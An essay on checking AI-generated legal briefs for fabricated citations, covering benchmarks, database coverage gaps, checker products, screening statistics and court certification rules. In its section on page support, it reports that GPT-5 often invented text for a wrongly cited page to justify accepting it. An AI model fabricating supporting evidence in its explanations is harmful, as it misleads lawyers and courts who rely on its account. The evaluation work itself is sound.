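LePhantomCite, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, contains 1,300 short texts. One thousand are excerpts from federal appellate briefs dated 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are statements of what a case held, which models wrote for the *Large Legal Fictions* study. The researchers checked these statements on Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

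They tested five models on 390 of the texts. Without search, a model had to judge each text from memory.

| Model | Precision without search | With search | Recall without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 63.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.1% | 27.8% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 20.2% | 45.5% | 65.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 24.5% | 33.9% | 57.7% |
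| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 15.1% | 35.5% | 47.1% |

Search raised every model's recall by 12 to 24 percentage points but helped precision much less. GPT-5's precision rose so little that the gain could be chance, and Gemini's fell. Even with search, more than half of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were sound. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

The next table shows the share of each error type that two of the models caught with search.

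| Error | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| Case name mismatch | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| Incorrect pinpoint page | 18.2% | 25.5% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% | 32.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0% | 49.6% |

The smaller Qwen model was almost as good as GPT-5 at finding errors that a lookup can settle, but it fell far behind when the agent had to read the opinion. GPT-5 used 46.6% of its steps to search inside opinions it had already found, compared with 35.3% for Qwen. Neither model could reliably check page numbers, because free databases lack the page breaks of the printed reporters.

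GPT-5's 84.0% for misrepresented content probably makes the task look easier than it is. The benchmark contains 416 errors of this type, and 258 of them are among its 300 statements of holdings, 86% of which are wrong. A model that flagged all 300 statements would catch all 258 errors.

The GPT-5 agent also found mistakes that nobody had planted. One brief cited "Plyer v. Doe" instead of *Plyler v. Doe*, and another gave 587 U.S. 460 instead of 567 U.S. 460. The researchers added such typos to the list of true errors. Lawyers made these mistakes years before ChatGPT was released, so a correct flag doesn't prove that a model wrote the brief.

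### From excerpts to whole briefs

The excerpts are much easier to handle than a full brief. Half of them contain no more than two different citations, and none has more than 17. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

The agent could take at most 30 steps per text, and GPT-5 used 16.9 on average. The texts average about 3.5 citations, so GPT-5 took roughly five steps per citation, and at that rate a brief with 100 citations would need nearly 500. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 36.7% of the texts, which explains a quarter of the missed errors that the researchers examined. Another fifth came from failures such as stopping before it had checked every citation. In 53.3% of the texts, it also repeated a search that gave it nothing new. These problems would probably get worse in longer documents.

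A whole brief could be easier to check in one respect, because a checker can notice without a database when the brief gives the same case two different names. The researchers removed that clue by making each planted change to a name or citation throughout the brief.

The planted errors also differ from the ones models make. To create non-existent citations, the researchers changed the volume, reporter or page to implausible values, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", which cites a reporter series that doesn't exist. This makes no difference to a lookup, but a model working from memory could spot such a citation more easily than *Varghese*, whose citation looks normal.

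### When a real case is missing

A failed lookup is weak evidence of fabrication when the database has gaps. CourtListener lacked 2,854 (about 10%) of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from the original briefs. Most of the missing citations had only a Westlaw or Lexis number.

The test texts included 129 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24.0% of them, GPT-OSS 43.4%, Qwen3-8B 51.9%, Gemini 58.9% and Qwen3.5 65.9%. Qwen3.5's high recall on non-existent cases is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the model often treated cases missing from CourtListener as fake.

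GPT-5 did not flag the other 98 citations. According to the paper's main text, GPT-5 verified 24 through other sources and left 60 undecided, while the appendix gives 41 and 40. By either count, it left at least 40 real citations undecided.

A failed lookup is also stronger evidence of fabrication when the model that wrote the citation fabricates more often. Suppose a set of 1,000 citations contains fabrications at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, so 66 are fabricated and 934 are real. If the lookup fails for every fabrication and for 10% of the real citations, it fails 159 times, and 41% of those failures are fabrications. At GPT-4o's lowest rate of 1.23%, only 11% of the failures are fabrications, and the rest are real cases missing from the database.

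The type of citation matters even more. If a database holds nearly every opinion in the Federal Reporter, the absence of "925 F.3d 1339" is strong evidence that the case is invented, but the absence of "1996 WL 451054" isn't evidence of fabrication if the database doesn't index Westlaw numbers. A good checker would therefore report "not covered" separately from "not found", and base its confidence on how complete the database is for that reporter and court.

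The opposite mistake is to accept a case because its name turns up in a search. GPT-5 confirmed some missing citations by finding opinions that cited them. That is reasonable for briefs from before 2022, but opinions such as Castel's now contain invented citations too. UNC Law Library reported in June 2026 that Lexis was adding a warning box to decisions that contain unverifiable citations. A checker needs to find the opinion itself, or at least read the passage where another court mentions the case.

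### The same answers checked against two databases

An incomplete database can also distort measurements of how often models fabricate. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) collected 400 answers to questions about Ukrainian law, 100 from each of four commercial models. It scored each answer against two versions of a citation graph, a record of which court decisions cite which statutes. The score is the share of the answer's statute citations that appear in the graph.

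| | Sparse graph | Dense graph |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records | About 467,000 | About 331 million |
| Average score, by model | 0.791 to 0.855 | 0.989 to 0.999 |
| Apparent hallucination rate | 15% to 21% | 0.1% to 1.1% |

Almost all the apparent hallucinations came from gaps in the sparse graph. One answer on customs violations cited Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which form the chapter on that subject. The sparse graph contained none of the six, so the answer scored zero.

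To show that coverage alone could explain the change, Ovcharov simulated smaller graphs by keeping a random share p of the records in the dense one. If court decisions cite an article k times, the chance that it remains in the smaller graph is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At the sparse graph's size, p is about 0.16%. An article with 1,000 citations would have about an 80% chance of remaining in the graph, and one with 100 citations only about 15%. This simple model predicted the sparse graph's scores to within 0.018 on average, using no information about the language models. Bringing all four language models within 0.05 of their full scores took about 9.6 million records, twenty times as many as the sparse graph had.

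An independent register of statutes showed that the dense graph was more accurate. All 54 different citations that the sparse graph had rejected from a fifth system, which searched court decisions before answering, were real articles. The dense graph rejected only four citations across all five systems. Two were fabrications, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. Another was a real article that no collected decision cited. The last, Article 261 of the Labour Code, may have been repealed, but Ovcharov couldn't tell from the register.

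The lookup became useful for detecting invented article numbers when it used the dense graph, but the four models' scores were too close to rank on 100 questions. The sparse graph couldn't reliably rank them either.

The same problem would affect tests of confidence scores. If researchers labeled citations using an incomplete database, they would mark many real but rarely cited provisions as fabricated. A score that was merely low for obscure law would then appear to detect fabrications.

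### Does the cited page support the claim?

Giving a model the right text doesn't solve the problem of misrepresented authority. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a paragraph with one marked citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation had no page number. The models had to say whether the source supported the claim and explain why. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, all to case law.

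Verma created errors by replacing the cited case with an unrelated one or by changing only the page number. In the opinions, Verma also substituted another case from the same document. Across 14 model configurations, models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the substitutes from the same document. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table shows four of the models.

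| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Briefs | Sound citations flagged, opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 59.8% | 82.0% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 82.7% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 79.6% | 34.9% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

The models made most of their mistakes by accepting a wrong page from the right case because its subject matched. Pages from the same case usually concern the same dispute. In one example, a court had quoted a case for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the citation from page 364 to page 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 still accepted it and attributed to the page a sentence that wasn't there. It invented text like this in its explanations for about two thirds of the wrong pages it missed, so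 a lawyer who relied on an explanation could be misled about both the citation and what the page says.

Ordinary software could have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. A text search would detect the mismatch without legal judgment, although it would need to allow for small differences in spelling and punctuation.

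Verma then told the models to check that quotations appeared on the page and that the page itself supported the claim. For opinions, the share of wrong pages that GPT-5.4 caught with high reasoning effort rose from 59.8% to 73.2%, but the share of sound citations it flagged also rose, from 13.1% to 19.5%. Verma concludes that the instruction made models more likely to flag citations in general rather than more selective. Claude Opus 4.6's results suggest otherwise, since it caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and flagged only one point more of the sound citations. But yes-or-no answers can't show whether a model has become better at telling good citations from bad or just flags more readily. With numerical confidence scores, researchers could find out by comparing the models at the same false alarm rate.

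The test only approximates misrepresented authority. A case can support a claim even if the page number is wrong, and some of the new pages may have supported the claim by chance. Three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, on samples of 23 citations each. Verma's preliminary tests with closely related cases, such as one that criticizes another, suggest that these substitutions may be even harder to detect than wrong pages.

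An earlier Princeton thesis, *Fact or Fiction?* (Ma, 2025), reached a more optimistic conclusion, that large models can reliably evaluate legal content. Ma gave five models legal questions with AI-generated answers and the sources those answers cited, and asked whether each answer contained hallucinations. Some answers had planted errors, and others came from Westlaw's AI research tool. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did much better than three Llama models. In Verma's tests, however, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about a third of the sound citations in opinions and half of those in briefs, which limits how far Ma's conclusion extends.

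### A match score from scientific writing

A checker can score a citation by how well it matches the closest real source. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific writing that searches publication indexes for the most likely paper. A model then compares the paper's title, authors, year and identifiers with those in the citation and scores the match from 0 to 10. The system classifies a reference as fabricated if it scores below 1.25, as correct if it scores at least 7.25, and otherwise as a real paper cited with a minor error.

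The researchers chose these cutoffs on 190 physics citations and tested them on another 792. About a third were intact, and GPT-4o-mini had altered or invented the rest. The system's F1 score was 98.3 for fabricated references, 86.1 for correct ones and 81.7 for minor errors, an average of 88.7. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same citations directly, it averaged 68.7 from memory and 81.2 with web search. Adding worked examples raised that to 82.9. Most of the improvement over memory came from search, but comparing fields against a specific source helped further.

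The match score could suit legal citations because it shows how close a citation is to a real one, so a misspelled party name would score higher than an invented case. But physics is an unusually favorable field, since 85% of the test papers were available on a single free website. One wrong digit in a legal citation's volume number can also lead to an unrelated case, while a paper cited with the wrong year is still easy to find by its title. *CITECHECK* has a second model review suspicious matches to guard against a similar problem, in which a real web address accompanies the wrong title, but *CITECHECK* doesn't check whether a paper supports the claim that cites it.

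### What commercial checkers display

Lawyers increasingly have reason to check the other side's filings as well as their own. Verma notes that in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court declined to award sanctions to opposing lawyers who hadn't alerted it to fabricated citations. Black's ABA Journal column *Fighting Hallucinations* lists seven products that check citations. They display different kinds of results, and a percentage in one may not measure the same thing as a percentage in another.

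LawDroid's CiteCheck AI, which is unrelated to the physics system, looks up cases in CourtListener and marks each citation as valid or invalid, with a confidence level. The journalist Bob Ambrogi tested it in *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (LawNext, 2025). The tool caught all the invented cases in the *Mata* filing and the fakes that Ambrogi had added to an old brief. It also rejected a real case, *Detroit Free Press v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, because the database spells out "United States Department of Justice", which made the two names 71.7% similar when the tool requires 80%. That percentage measures similarity in spelling, not the probability that the case exists. Real cases with only a Westlaw number got the same message as the invented ones.

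Clearbrief compares each sentence with the source it cites, gives the sentence a semantic score, and flags low scores. A score based on similar meaning may have the same weakness that Verma found in language models, because a passage can closely match the subject of a sentence without supporting it. The company told LawNext that its product can also match Westlaw numbers to cases in other databases. Benchly, another product on Black's list, offers a "sentiment score" for whether a case fits the text that cites it.

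BriefCatch's RealityCheck uses three colors instead of a number. According to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026), the tool first checks the volume, court and case name against databases without using AI. A model then checks the quotation and the proposition. The company's published example is a single brief that a federal appeals court had already criticized.

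Filevine's checker gives each citation one of six labels: verified, unverified, suspect, ambiguous, mischaracterized or wrong case name. A reviewer can tell from the label what kind of problem to look for, which a single number wouldn't show. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes an unpublished evaluation by the company, based on filings from 68 matters in which a judge had found suspected AI errors. Of 2,073 citations, the checker verified 61.8% and flagged 38.2%, including 8.4% that it rated severe. Filevine says the checker caught the same defects the courts had identified.

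Every filing in that sample came from a matter with known problems, so the evaluation can't show how often the checker would flag a sound brief. It also gives no count of the flagged citations that were wrong. According to Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS*, the company excluded nine matters in which the court found no AI hallucination, usually because someone had accidentally misquoted a source or misattributed a statement. Those filings could have shown how the checker treats ordinary human mistakes.

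Of the tests described in these accounts, Ambrogi's trial of CiteCheck AI, which covered only two documents, comes closest to being independent. None of the accounts cites an outside study that measured both missed errors and false alarms. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies could use LePhantomCite to audit such products before buying them.

### Where confidence could add to a lookup

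A confidence score adds little when a complete database contains the case or clearly lacks it. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers every jurisdiction and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that considered "a simple search on CanLII" enough to find out whether a case exists. American courts can't assume such complete coverage, and unreported decisions are the most obvious gap.

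For those decisions, a score could help a reviewer choose which pending citations to look up first in a paid database. But a reviewing model has probably learned little about decisions that a free database lacks, so its score may add little information beyond the failed lookup. The generating model's scores might add more, if they reflect whether it recalled the case or guessed.

Searching for other details in the citation may be more productive. When the GPT-5 agent couldn't find *Alamar Ranch v. County of Boise* under its Westlaw number, it searched the web for the point that the brief had attributed to the case. It found the court document on a government website, with a date that matched the citation. The agent concluded that the Westlaw number was probably right, though it had no direct proof. This is a fair way to express confidence because a reviewer can see the evidence behind it.

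In jurisdictions that databases cover poorly, a confidence score may not make up for the missing law, because the score can also fail on unfamiliar law. In Alrajeh's test, models mostly cited the wrong articles of the Saudi data protection law but remained highly confident. Building a local collection of statutes, even an incomplete one, may help more than developing a more elaborate score.

Disputes over what a case holds are a more promising use for a reviewing model, since no lookup can settle them and even experts disagree. Lawyers use services called citators to see whether later courts have rejected or limited a decision. Legal Tech Monitor recounts a 2018 study by the law librarian Paul Hellyer of 357 later citations that at least one of three citators had labeled as negative. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53. Disagreement looks more common in this sample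 than it is across all citations, because the sample left out those that no citator labeled as negative. Still, *Is it a "Good" Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) calls the result "a stunning assessment" of a vital resource.

Verma's three analysts agreed more on whether citations supported claims. They were unanimous on nine of ten citations from opinions and eight of ten from briefs. For the rest, a score of 0.6 could mean that about 60% of qualified lawyers would accept the citation. To test such a score, researchers would need several lawyers to judge each citation independently, and would have to record each lawyer's judgment instead of a single right answer.

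## Would a document score help decide which filings to check first?

A court could use a document score to decide which filings to check first, with clerks still checking every filing but starting with the lowest-scoring ones. It could also have clerks check only the filings that score below a threshold. That would save much more time, but it needs far stronger evidence that the score is reliable, because nobody would check a filing that wrongly scored above the threshold.

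### A thousand filings

Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings, of which 50 (5%) contain a fabrication. A document score correctly flags 40 of those 50 (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%), for a total of 135 flagged filings. The 865 unflagged filings include the 10 with a fabrication that the score missed.

If the clerks check every filing but start with the flagged ones, they reach a filing with a fabrication at position 168 on average, compared with about 500 in random order. A score that couldn't tell these filings from the rest would leave the average at about 500, so a court that uses a score only to reorder its checks risks little.

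If the clerks check only the 135 flagged filings, they find 40 fabrications, whereas 135 random checks would find about 7. Compared with checking all 1,000 filings, this saves 865 checks but misses 10 fabrications. If the court previously checked none, it catches 40 more fabrications, provided that judges and opposing lawyers keep reading the other filings as carefully as they do now.

The results change a lot with the base rate, even if the score flags the same shares of faulty and sound filings.

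| | 1% base rate | 5% base rate | 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings with a fabrication | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Flagged filings | 107 | 135 | 240 |
| Rightly flagged | 8 | 40 | 160 |
| Precision | 7% | 30% | 67% |
| Fabrications missed | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Unflagged filings per missed fabrication | 447 | 87 | 19 |

At a base rate of 1%, 99 of the 107 flags are false alarms, and clerks who keep finding nothing may stop taking flags seriously. At 20%, two thirds of the flags are right, but 40 fabrications go unflagged. A low base rate therefore makes a flag less informative but makes it safer to exempt unflagged filings from checking. Nobody knows the base rate for court filings, and it probably differs between licensed lawyers and people who represent themselves.

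### Choosing a threshold

Let C be the cost of checking a filing and M the loss that the check prevents if the filing contains a fabrication. If s is the probability that the filing contains none, a check is worthwhile when

(1 − s) × M > C, or equivalently s < 1 − C ÷ M.

Suppose a check takes a clerk 30 minutes and a missed fabrication loses the court 10 hours. C ÷ M is then 0.05, so the court should check every filing that scores below 0.95. At the 5% base rate, an unflagged filing has a 1.2% chance of containing a fabrication, so skipping it loses the court about 7 minutes on average, well below the 30 minutes a check takes. At the 20% base rate, the chance is 5.3% and the average loss is about 32 minutes, which is longer than a check. The court should then check every filing and use the score only to decide which to check first.

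This rule needs calibrated scores. If only 90% of the filings scored 0.97 are sound, the court would still skip them all, saving 30 minutes on each but losing an average of 60. The scores have to be accurate near the threshold for skipping a filing, and a low average calibration error doesn't guarantee that.

Long briefs also take longer to check. When time is short, clerks would find more faulty filings per hour by sorting on (1 − s) ÷ checking time. A brief with a 10% risk that takes 20 minutes to check would then come before one with a 30% risk that takes three hours.

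For a drafter, M can be much larger because it includes sanctions and damage to the client's case. If a missed fabrication does as much harm as losing 200 hours of work, and a check still takes 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.9975. Supporting a score that high at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 1,200 checked briefs with no fabrications.

### How model confidence worked in literature reviews

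No comparable test of confidence scores on court filings seems to exist, but medical researchers face a similar screening problem. A systematic review begins with thousands of abstracts, and people have to pick the few papers that belong in it. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) tested language models on two psychiatric reviews that people had already screened. For each abstract, a model decided whether to include the paper and stated its confidence from 0 to 1.

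One review, about monitoring mental health with phones and wearable devices, included 63 papers from 821 abstracts, a base rate of 7.7%. The other, about early symptoms before psychosis, included 71 papers from 7,741 abstracts, a base rate of 0.9%. The table shows each model's precision and the share of the final papers it found.

| Model | Found, monitoring review | Precision | Found, psychosis review | Precision |
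|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 28% | 80% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 98% | 19% | 14% | 6% |
| Gemini Flash | 98% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 92% | 38% | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 41% | 52% | 16% |

GPT-5 nano missed about one paper in 60 on the monitoring review but 61 of 71 on the psychosis review, so the first result would have been a poor guide to the second.

The models that found the most papers were often badly calibrated. In the monitoring review, people had selected 191 abstracts for full reading. Measured against those decisions, Claude Sonnet had the lowest ECE, 0.05, but found only 31% of the 191. GPT-5 nano found 81% with an ECE of 0.25, and Gemini Flash found 73% with an ECE of 0.28. GPT-4o mini was an exception, with the worst ECE, 0.51, and only 56% found.

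The calibration figures for the final lists of papers are less reliable. GPT-5's ECE in the monitoring review is 0.08 when measured against the 191 abstracts and 0.40 when measured against the 63 final papers, although its decisions were the same in both cases. Only 128 of the 821 labels differ between the two lists, which can change ECE by at most 128 ÷ 821, or 0.16. The two figures differ by 0.32, so they can't come from the same calculation on the same abstracts.

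Godhwani and Benrimoh also paired models. Grok 4 Fast made a decision, GPT-5 nano reviewed it with Grok's answer and confidence in view, and the pair's score was the average of the two confidences. Against the papers that people had sent on for a full reading, with a rule that kept a paper if either model wanted it, the results were:

| | ECE, monitoring review | AUROC | ECE, psychosis review | AUROC |
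|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast alone | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Pair | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Pairing improved calibration in both reviews, but in the psychosis review it ranked papers no better than Grok alone. AUROC against that review's final list did rise from 0.70 to 0.84, but the pair found 31 of the 71 papers, the same number as Grok alone, and wrongly kept 396 others instead of 159. A court that bought a paired system for its lower calibration error might catch no more fabrications than before.

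The researchers propose that a person still read every abstract, with the models replacing the second human reader that careful reviews normally use. If the models reject a paper but the person accepts it, the paper stays in. At 30 seconds per abstract, this would cut human screening time for the psychosis review from 129 hours to 64.5.

In a literature review, an abstract usually contains the information needed to decide whether a paper fits. A model that is given only a legal brief has a harder task than the models in this study had, because the brief can't show whether the cases it cites exist. Looking the cases up in a database would make up for much of this.

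### Moving a score to a new court

Godhwani and Benrimoh looked into why the models did so much worse on the psychosis review. Its papers were older, with shorter abstracts, and more of them were behind paywalls. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, used as a pair, missed 30 of the 55 final papers without free access, but only 2 of the 16 with it. The models may have seen the free papers in training, so some of their success in the monitoring review may have come from familiarity. The evidence is tentative, because some papers classed as closed may have had free copies elsewhere, and the effects of age and access are hard to separate.

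Legal filings could produce the same drop. A score tested on briefs that cite many well-known federal appeals cases would also be used on filings that cite unreported trial court orders, which are often behind paywalls. The writing also changes when filers switch to a new drafting model, and a motion in a landlord-tenant case cites different law from an appellate brief.

Even if a score recognizes fabrications as well as before, a new base rate makes its values wrong. Suppose that a court with a 20% base rate adopts a score calibrated at 5%. If sound and faulty filings still get the same spread of scores as in the old court, the court can correct the odds that a filing contains a fabrication:

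new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds in the new court ÷ base-rate odds in the old court).

The base-rate odds are 1 to 4 in the new court and 1 to 19 in the old one, so every filing's odds go up by a factor of 4.75. A filing scored 0.99 has old odds of 1 to 99 and should now score about 0.954. This shift makes exemptions less reliable but doesn't change the order of the filings. The fall in recall between the two psychiatric reviews is a more serious problem, and no formula based on the base rate can correct it.

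Small changes to the system can matter as much as a new setting. When the researchers rewrote the psychosis criteria to favor inclusion, Grok 4 Fast found 60 of the 71 papers instead of 31, but wrongly kept 1,896 others instead of 159. GPT-5 mini found 57 papers alone, but it and Grok together found only 39 under a rule that kept any paper either model selected. The pair should have found at least 57, so GPT-5 mini apparently made different decisions in the two runs. A court should therefore test whether the same filing gets a similar score when scored twice.

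### Finding out what the score missed

A court that checks only flagged filings learns how many flags were right but not how many fabrications it missed. It can estimate the number missed by checking a random sample of unflagged filings. Suppose clerks fully check 200 of the 865 unflagged filings, chosen at random, and find 2 with a fabrication. That suggests about 1% of the unflagged filings, or about 9, contain one. With the 40 fabrications found through flags, this puts the score's recall at about 82%. The estimate is rough, since the true number of misses could plausibly be from 2 to about 30, which would put recall between 57% and 95%.

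A small sample with no fabrications is weak evidence that the score missed few of them. In the example with 10 misses, 100 random checks would find none of them 29% of the time, and after finding none, the 865 unflagged filings could still plausibly contain up to 24 fabrications. For a large, steady stream of filings, it takes about 600 checks without finding a fabrication to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of unflagged filings contain one. Lawyers who use software to search for relevant documents in litigation call this kind of check an elusion test.

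The checks have to include reading the cited opinions if the score is meant to detect misrepresented authority. Separate samples for each court and type of filer would show where the score fails. The checks would also have to continue after the court adopts the score, since a sample from January can't reveal a problem that a new drafting model causes in June.

### How people respond to displayed confidence

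How a score affects checking depends on the person who reads it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) examines two gaps between models and their users. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

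Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the explanations to reflect the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. This supports showing uncertainty to users, but it only brings their judgment closer to the model's. If the model is confident about an invented case, wording that reflects its confidence will make the reader confident too.

The study did not test lawyers or clerks on court filings, but its finding about length is a reason to be careful with checkers that add a long explanation to every verdict, especially as GPT-5 sometimes justified a wrong approval by inventing text for the cited page. A list of the citations the software couldn't confirm, with links to the opinions it did find, may help a clerk more. Clerks who do the random checks should not see the score, since a high score could make them read less carefully and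 overlook fabrications that the score missed.

The main argument against screening is that people will neglect whatever the score doesn't flag. The harm depends on how many fabrications they would have caught without it. Suppose that judges and clerks normally notice 15 of the 50 fabrications in 1,000 filings. With a score that flags 40 of the 50, the court would catch more, even if everyone stopped looking at the unflagged filings. But if the score caught only 14% in a new setting, as GPT-5 nano did with the final papers in the psychosis review, it would flag 7, and a court that relied on it would catch fewer than one with no score.

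Opposing lawyers might also check filings less carefully if they knew that the court screened them. More invented cases could then go unnoticed, because, as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports, opposing lawyers are often the ones who point them out. Filers could also run the same software before filing and edit until the score rises. This helps if they remove an invented case, but the lawyer in *Leiske* showed that an edit can make a fault harder to detect without correcting it.

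### The duty to verify

People who sign court documents have much less freedom to skip checks than the court does. Under *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies that its legal contentions are based on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Hicks recounts that Castel applied this standard in *Mata*, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

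A drafter could argue that running a well-tested score is part of a reasonable inquiry, but would have a much harder time arguing that it is enough on its own, since looking up a case takes a few minutes. Many newer rules and orders make that argument harder still by specifying what the signer has to do.

The federal appeals court in Denver has gone furthest. Its new rules require lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a person has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they violate this requirement, the court can refuse to consider the affected issue, strike the document, or affirm or dismiss the appeal, and it can also impose monetary sanctions. The court published the rules on November 20, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027 (Tenth Circuit, *FRAP and Local Rules*).

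Since June 2026, under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), every signer represents that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The signer also represents that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the statement about authorities has no such qualification. On that wording, a signer who cites an invented case has made a false representation, even if the citation had a high confidence score. Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, and the rule also covers people without a lawyer.

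Several other courts specify who must check, or how:

- Judge Olvera in the Southern District of Texas requires parties to certify that no filing will contain AI-drafted text, or that a person will check any such text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Yeary (2026) quotes the rule on the Drug and Device Law blog.
- The District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, from one of its judges, requires a signature from everyone who helped draft the filing. A person must have reviewed any AI-drafted language, even if someone edited it later, and all citations must refer to actual authorities.
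- The Southern District of New York's *Model Certification Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025), also from a single judge, asks filers what steps they took to verify every cited authority. It has a box for filers who did not review the document personally, next to a warning that this violates the court's rules.
- Connecticut's state judges require lawyers and self-represented filers to verify AI-produced citations independently and threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

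A California State Bar committee also advises that lawyers may not rely on AI output without confirming it through established, reliable sources, according to Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026). The company, which sells Westlaw, interviewed 17 judges, lawyers and technology experts, and most of the legal experts thought existing rules already covered AI well enough.

Under all of these rules, a drafter can use confidence scores to decide which citations to check first or check again, but cannot use them to skip the others. The rules apply to the people who file documents, not to how clerks choose which filings to review, so signers have the same duties even if a court exempts high-scoring filings from its own screening.

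Florida also limits where a court could get a score. Its supreme court barred lower courts from adding their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, because local orders had become inconsistent. That rule would probably also bar an order to hand over the generating model's confidence scores, so a lower court would have to compute a score itself, using a reviewing model or a lookup.

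### Screening by courts

Courts have good reasons to want help deciding which filings to check. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 633,000 civil cases pending in the federal courts in 2025, and quote an Indiana ruling that called dealing with fake citations an "enormous waste of judicial resources". Bloomberg Government reports a shortage of federal judges, who say this work takes time from more pressing matters. In *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget*, Slomanson (2026) describes California courts under pressure to verify authorities more aggressively with resources that were already limited. A court that can check only 135 of 1,000 filings has a strong reason to choose a set that contains 40 fabrications over a random set that contains 7.

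Liu and colleagues propose automated screening when someone files a document, or just before. Clerks already look through some filings from people without lawyers, and they could spend more time helping those people if they had fewer fake citations to track down. A warning before filing would also let a filer remove an invented case before the other side pays a lawyer to look for it. But some of the 95 wrongly flagged filings in the example come from people without a lawyer to explain the mistake. A flag should therefore lead to a check, not an automatic rejection or a delay that the filer can't challenge.

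The court projects known so far use AI for tasks other than detecting fabricated citations. Liu and colleagues mention that Stanford and Los Angeles County have introduced AI tools that screen default judgments for defects. A court enters a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond. In February 2026, about six civil judges in the county began using Learned Hand, a product that summarizes motions and drafts tentative rulings, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Both projects show that a large court will let software read filings, but neither shows how well software detects fabricated citations.

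Vendors already sell such screening. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* offers courts software that looks for citations to nonexistent cases, text written by chatbots, and synthetic exhibits. The company says every signal prompts a person to review the filing and is never an automatic verdict. Before using the software to exempt filings from checking, a court would need to know its miss rate on that court's own documents. The court should also consider each signal separately, because a chatbot can write a brief that cites only real cases.

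Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, proposes that filers submit the cases they cite along with the document, so that software can review them on arrival. This would stop someone who has never looked for the opinions. It would not by itself have stopped the *Mata* filing, because LoDuca gave the court excerpts of the invented decisions when it asked for them. To catch invented opinions like these, the software would have to compare each submitted opinion with an independent copy.

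Courts may not need a confidence score to choose which filings get a lookup, because software can look up the citations in all of them. The Free Law Project's tool for developers, which Hicks describes, checks every citation in a brief at once against more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it can't find. But real citations can also fail the lookup. If the database lacks 10% of them, a sound brief with twenty citations has an 88% chance of at least one failed lookup, assuming the gaps are independent. The gaps actually cluster in unreported decisions, which lowers that chance, but a court that flagged every brief with a failed lookup could still flag a large part of its caseload.

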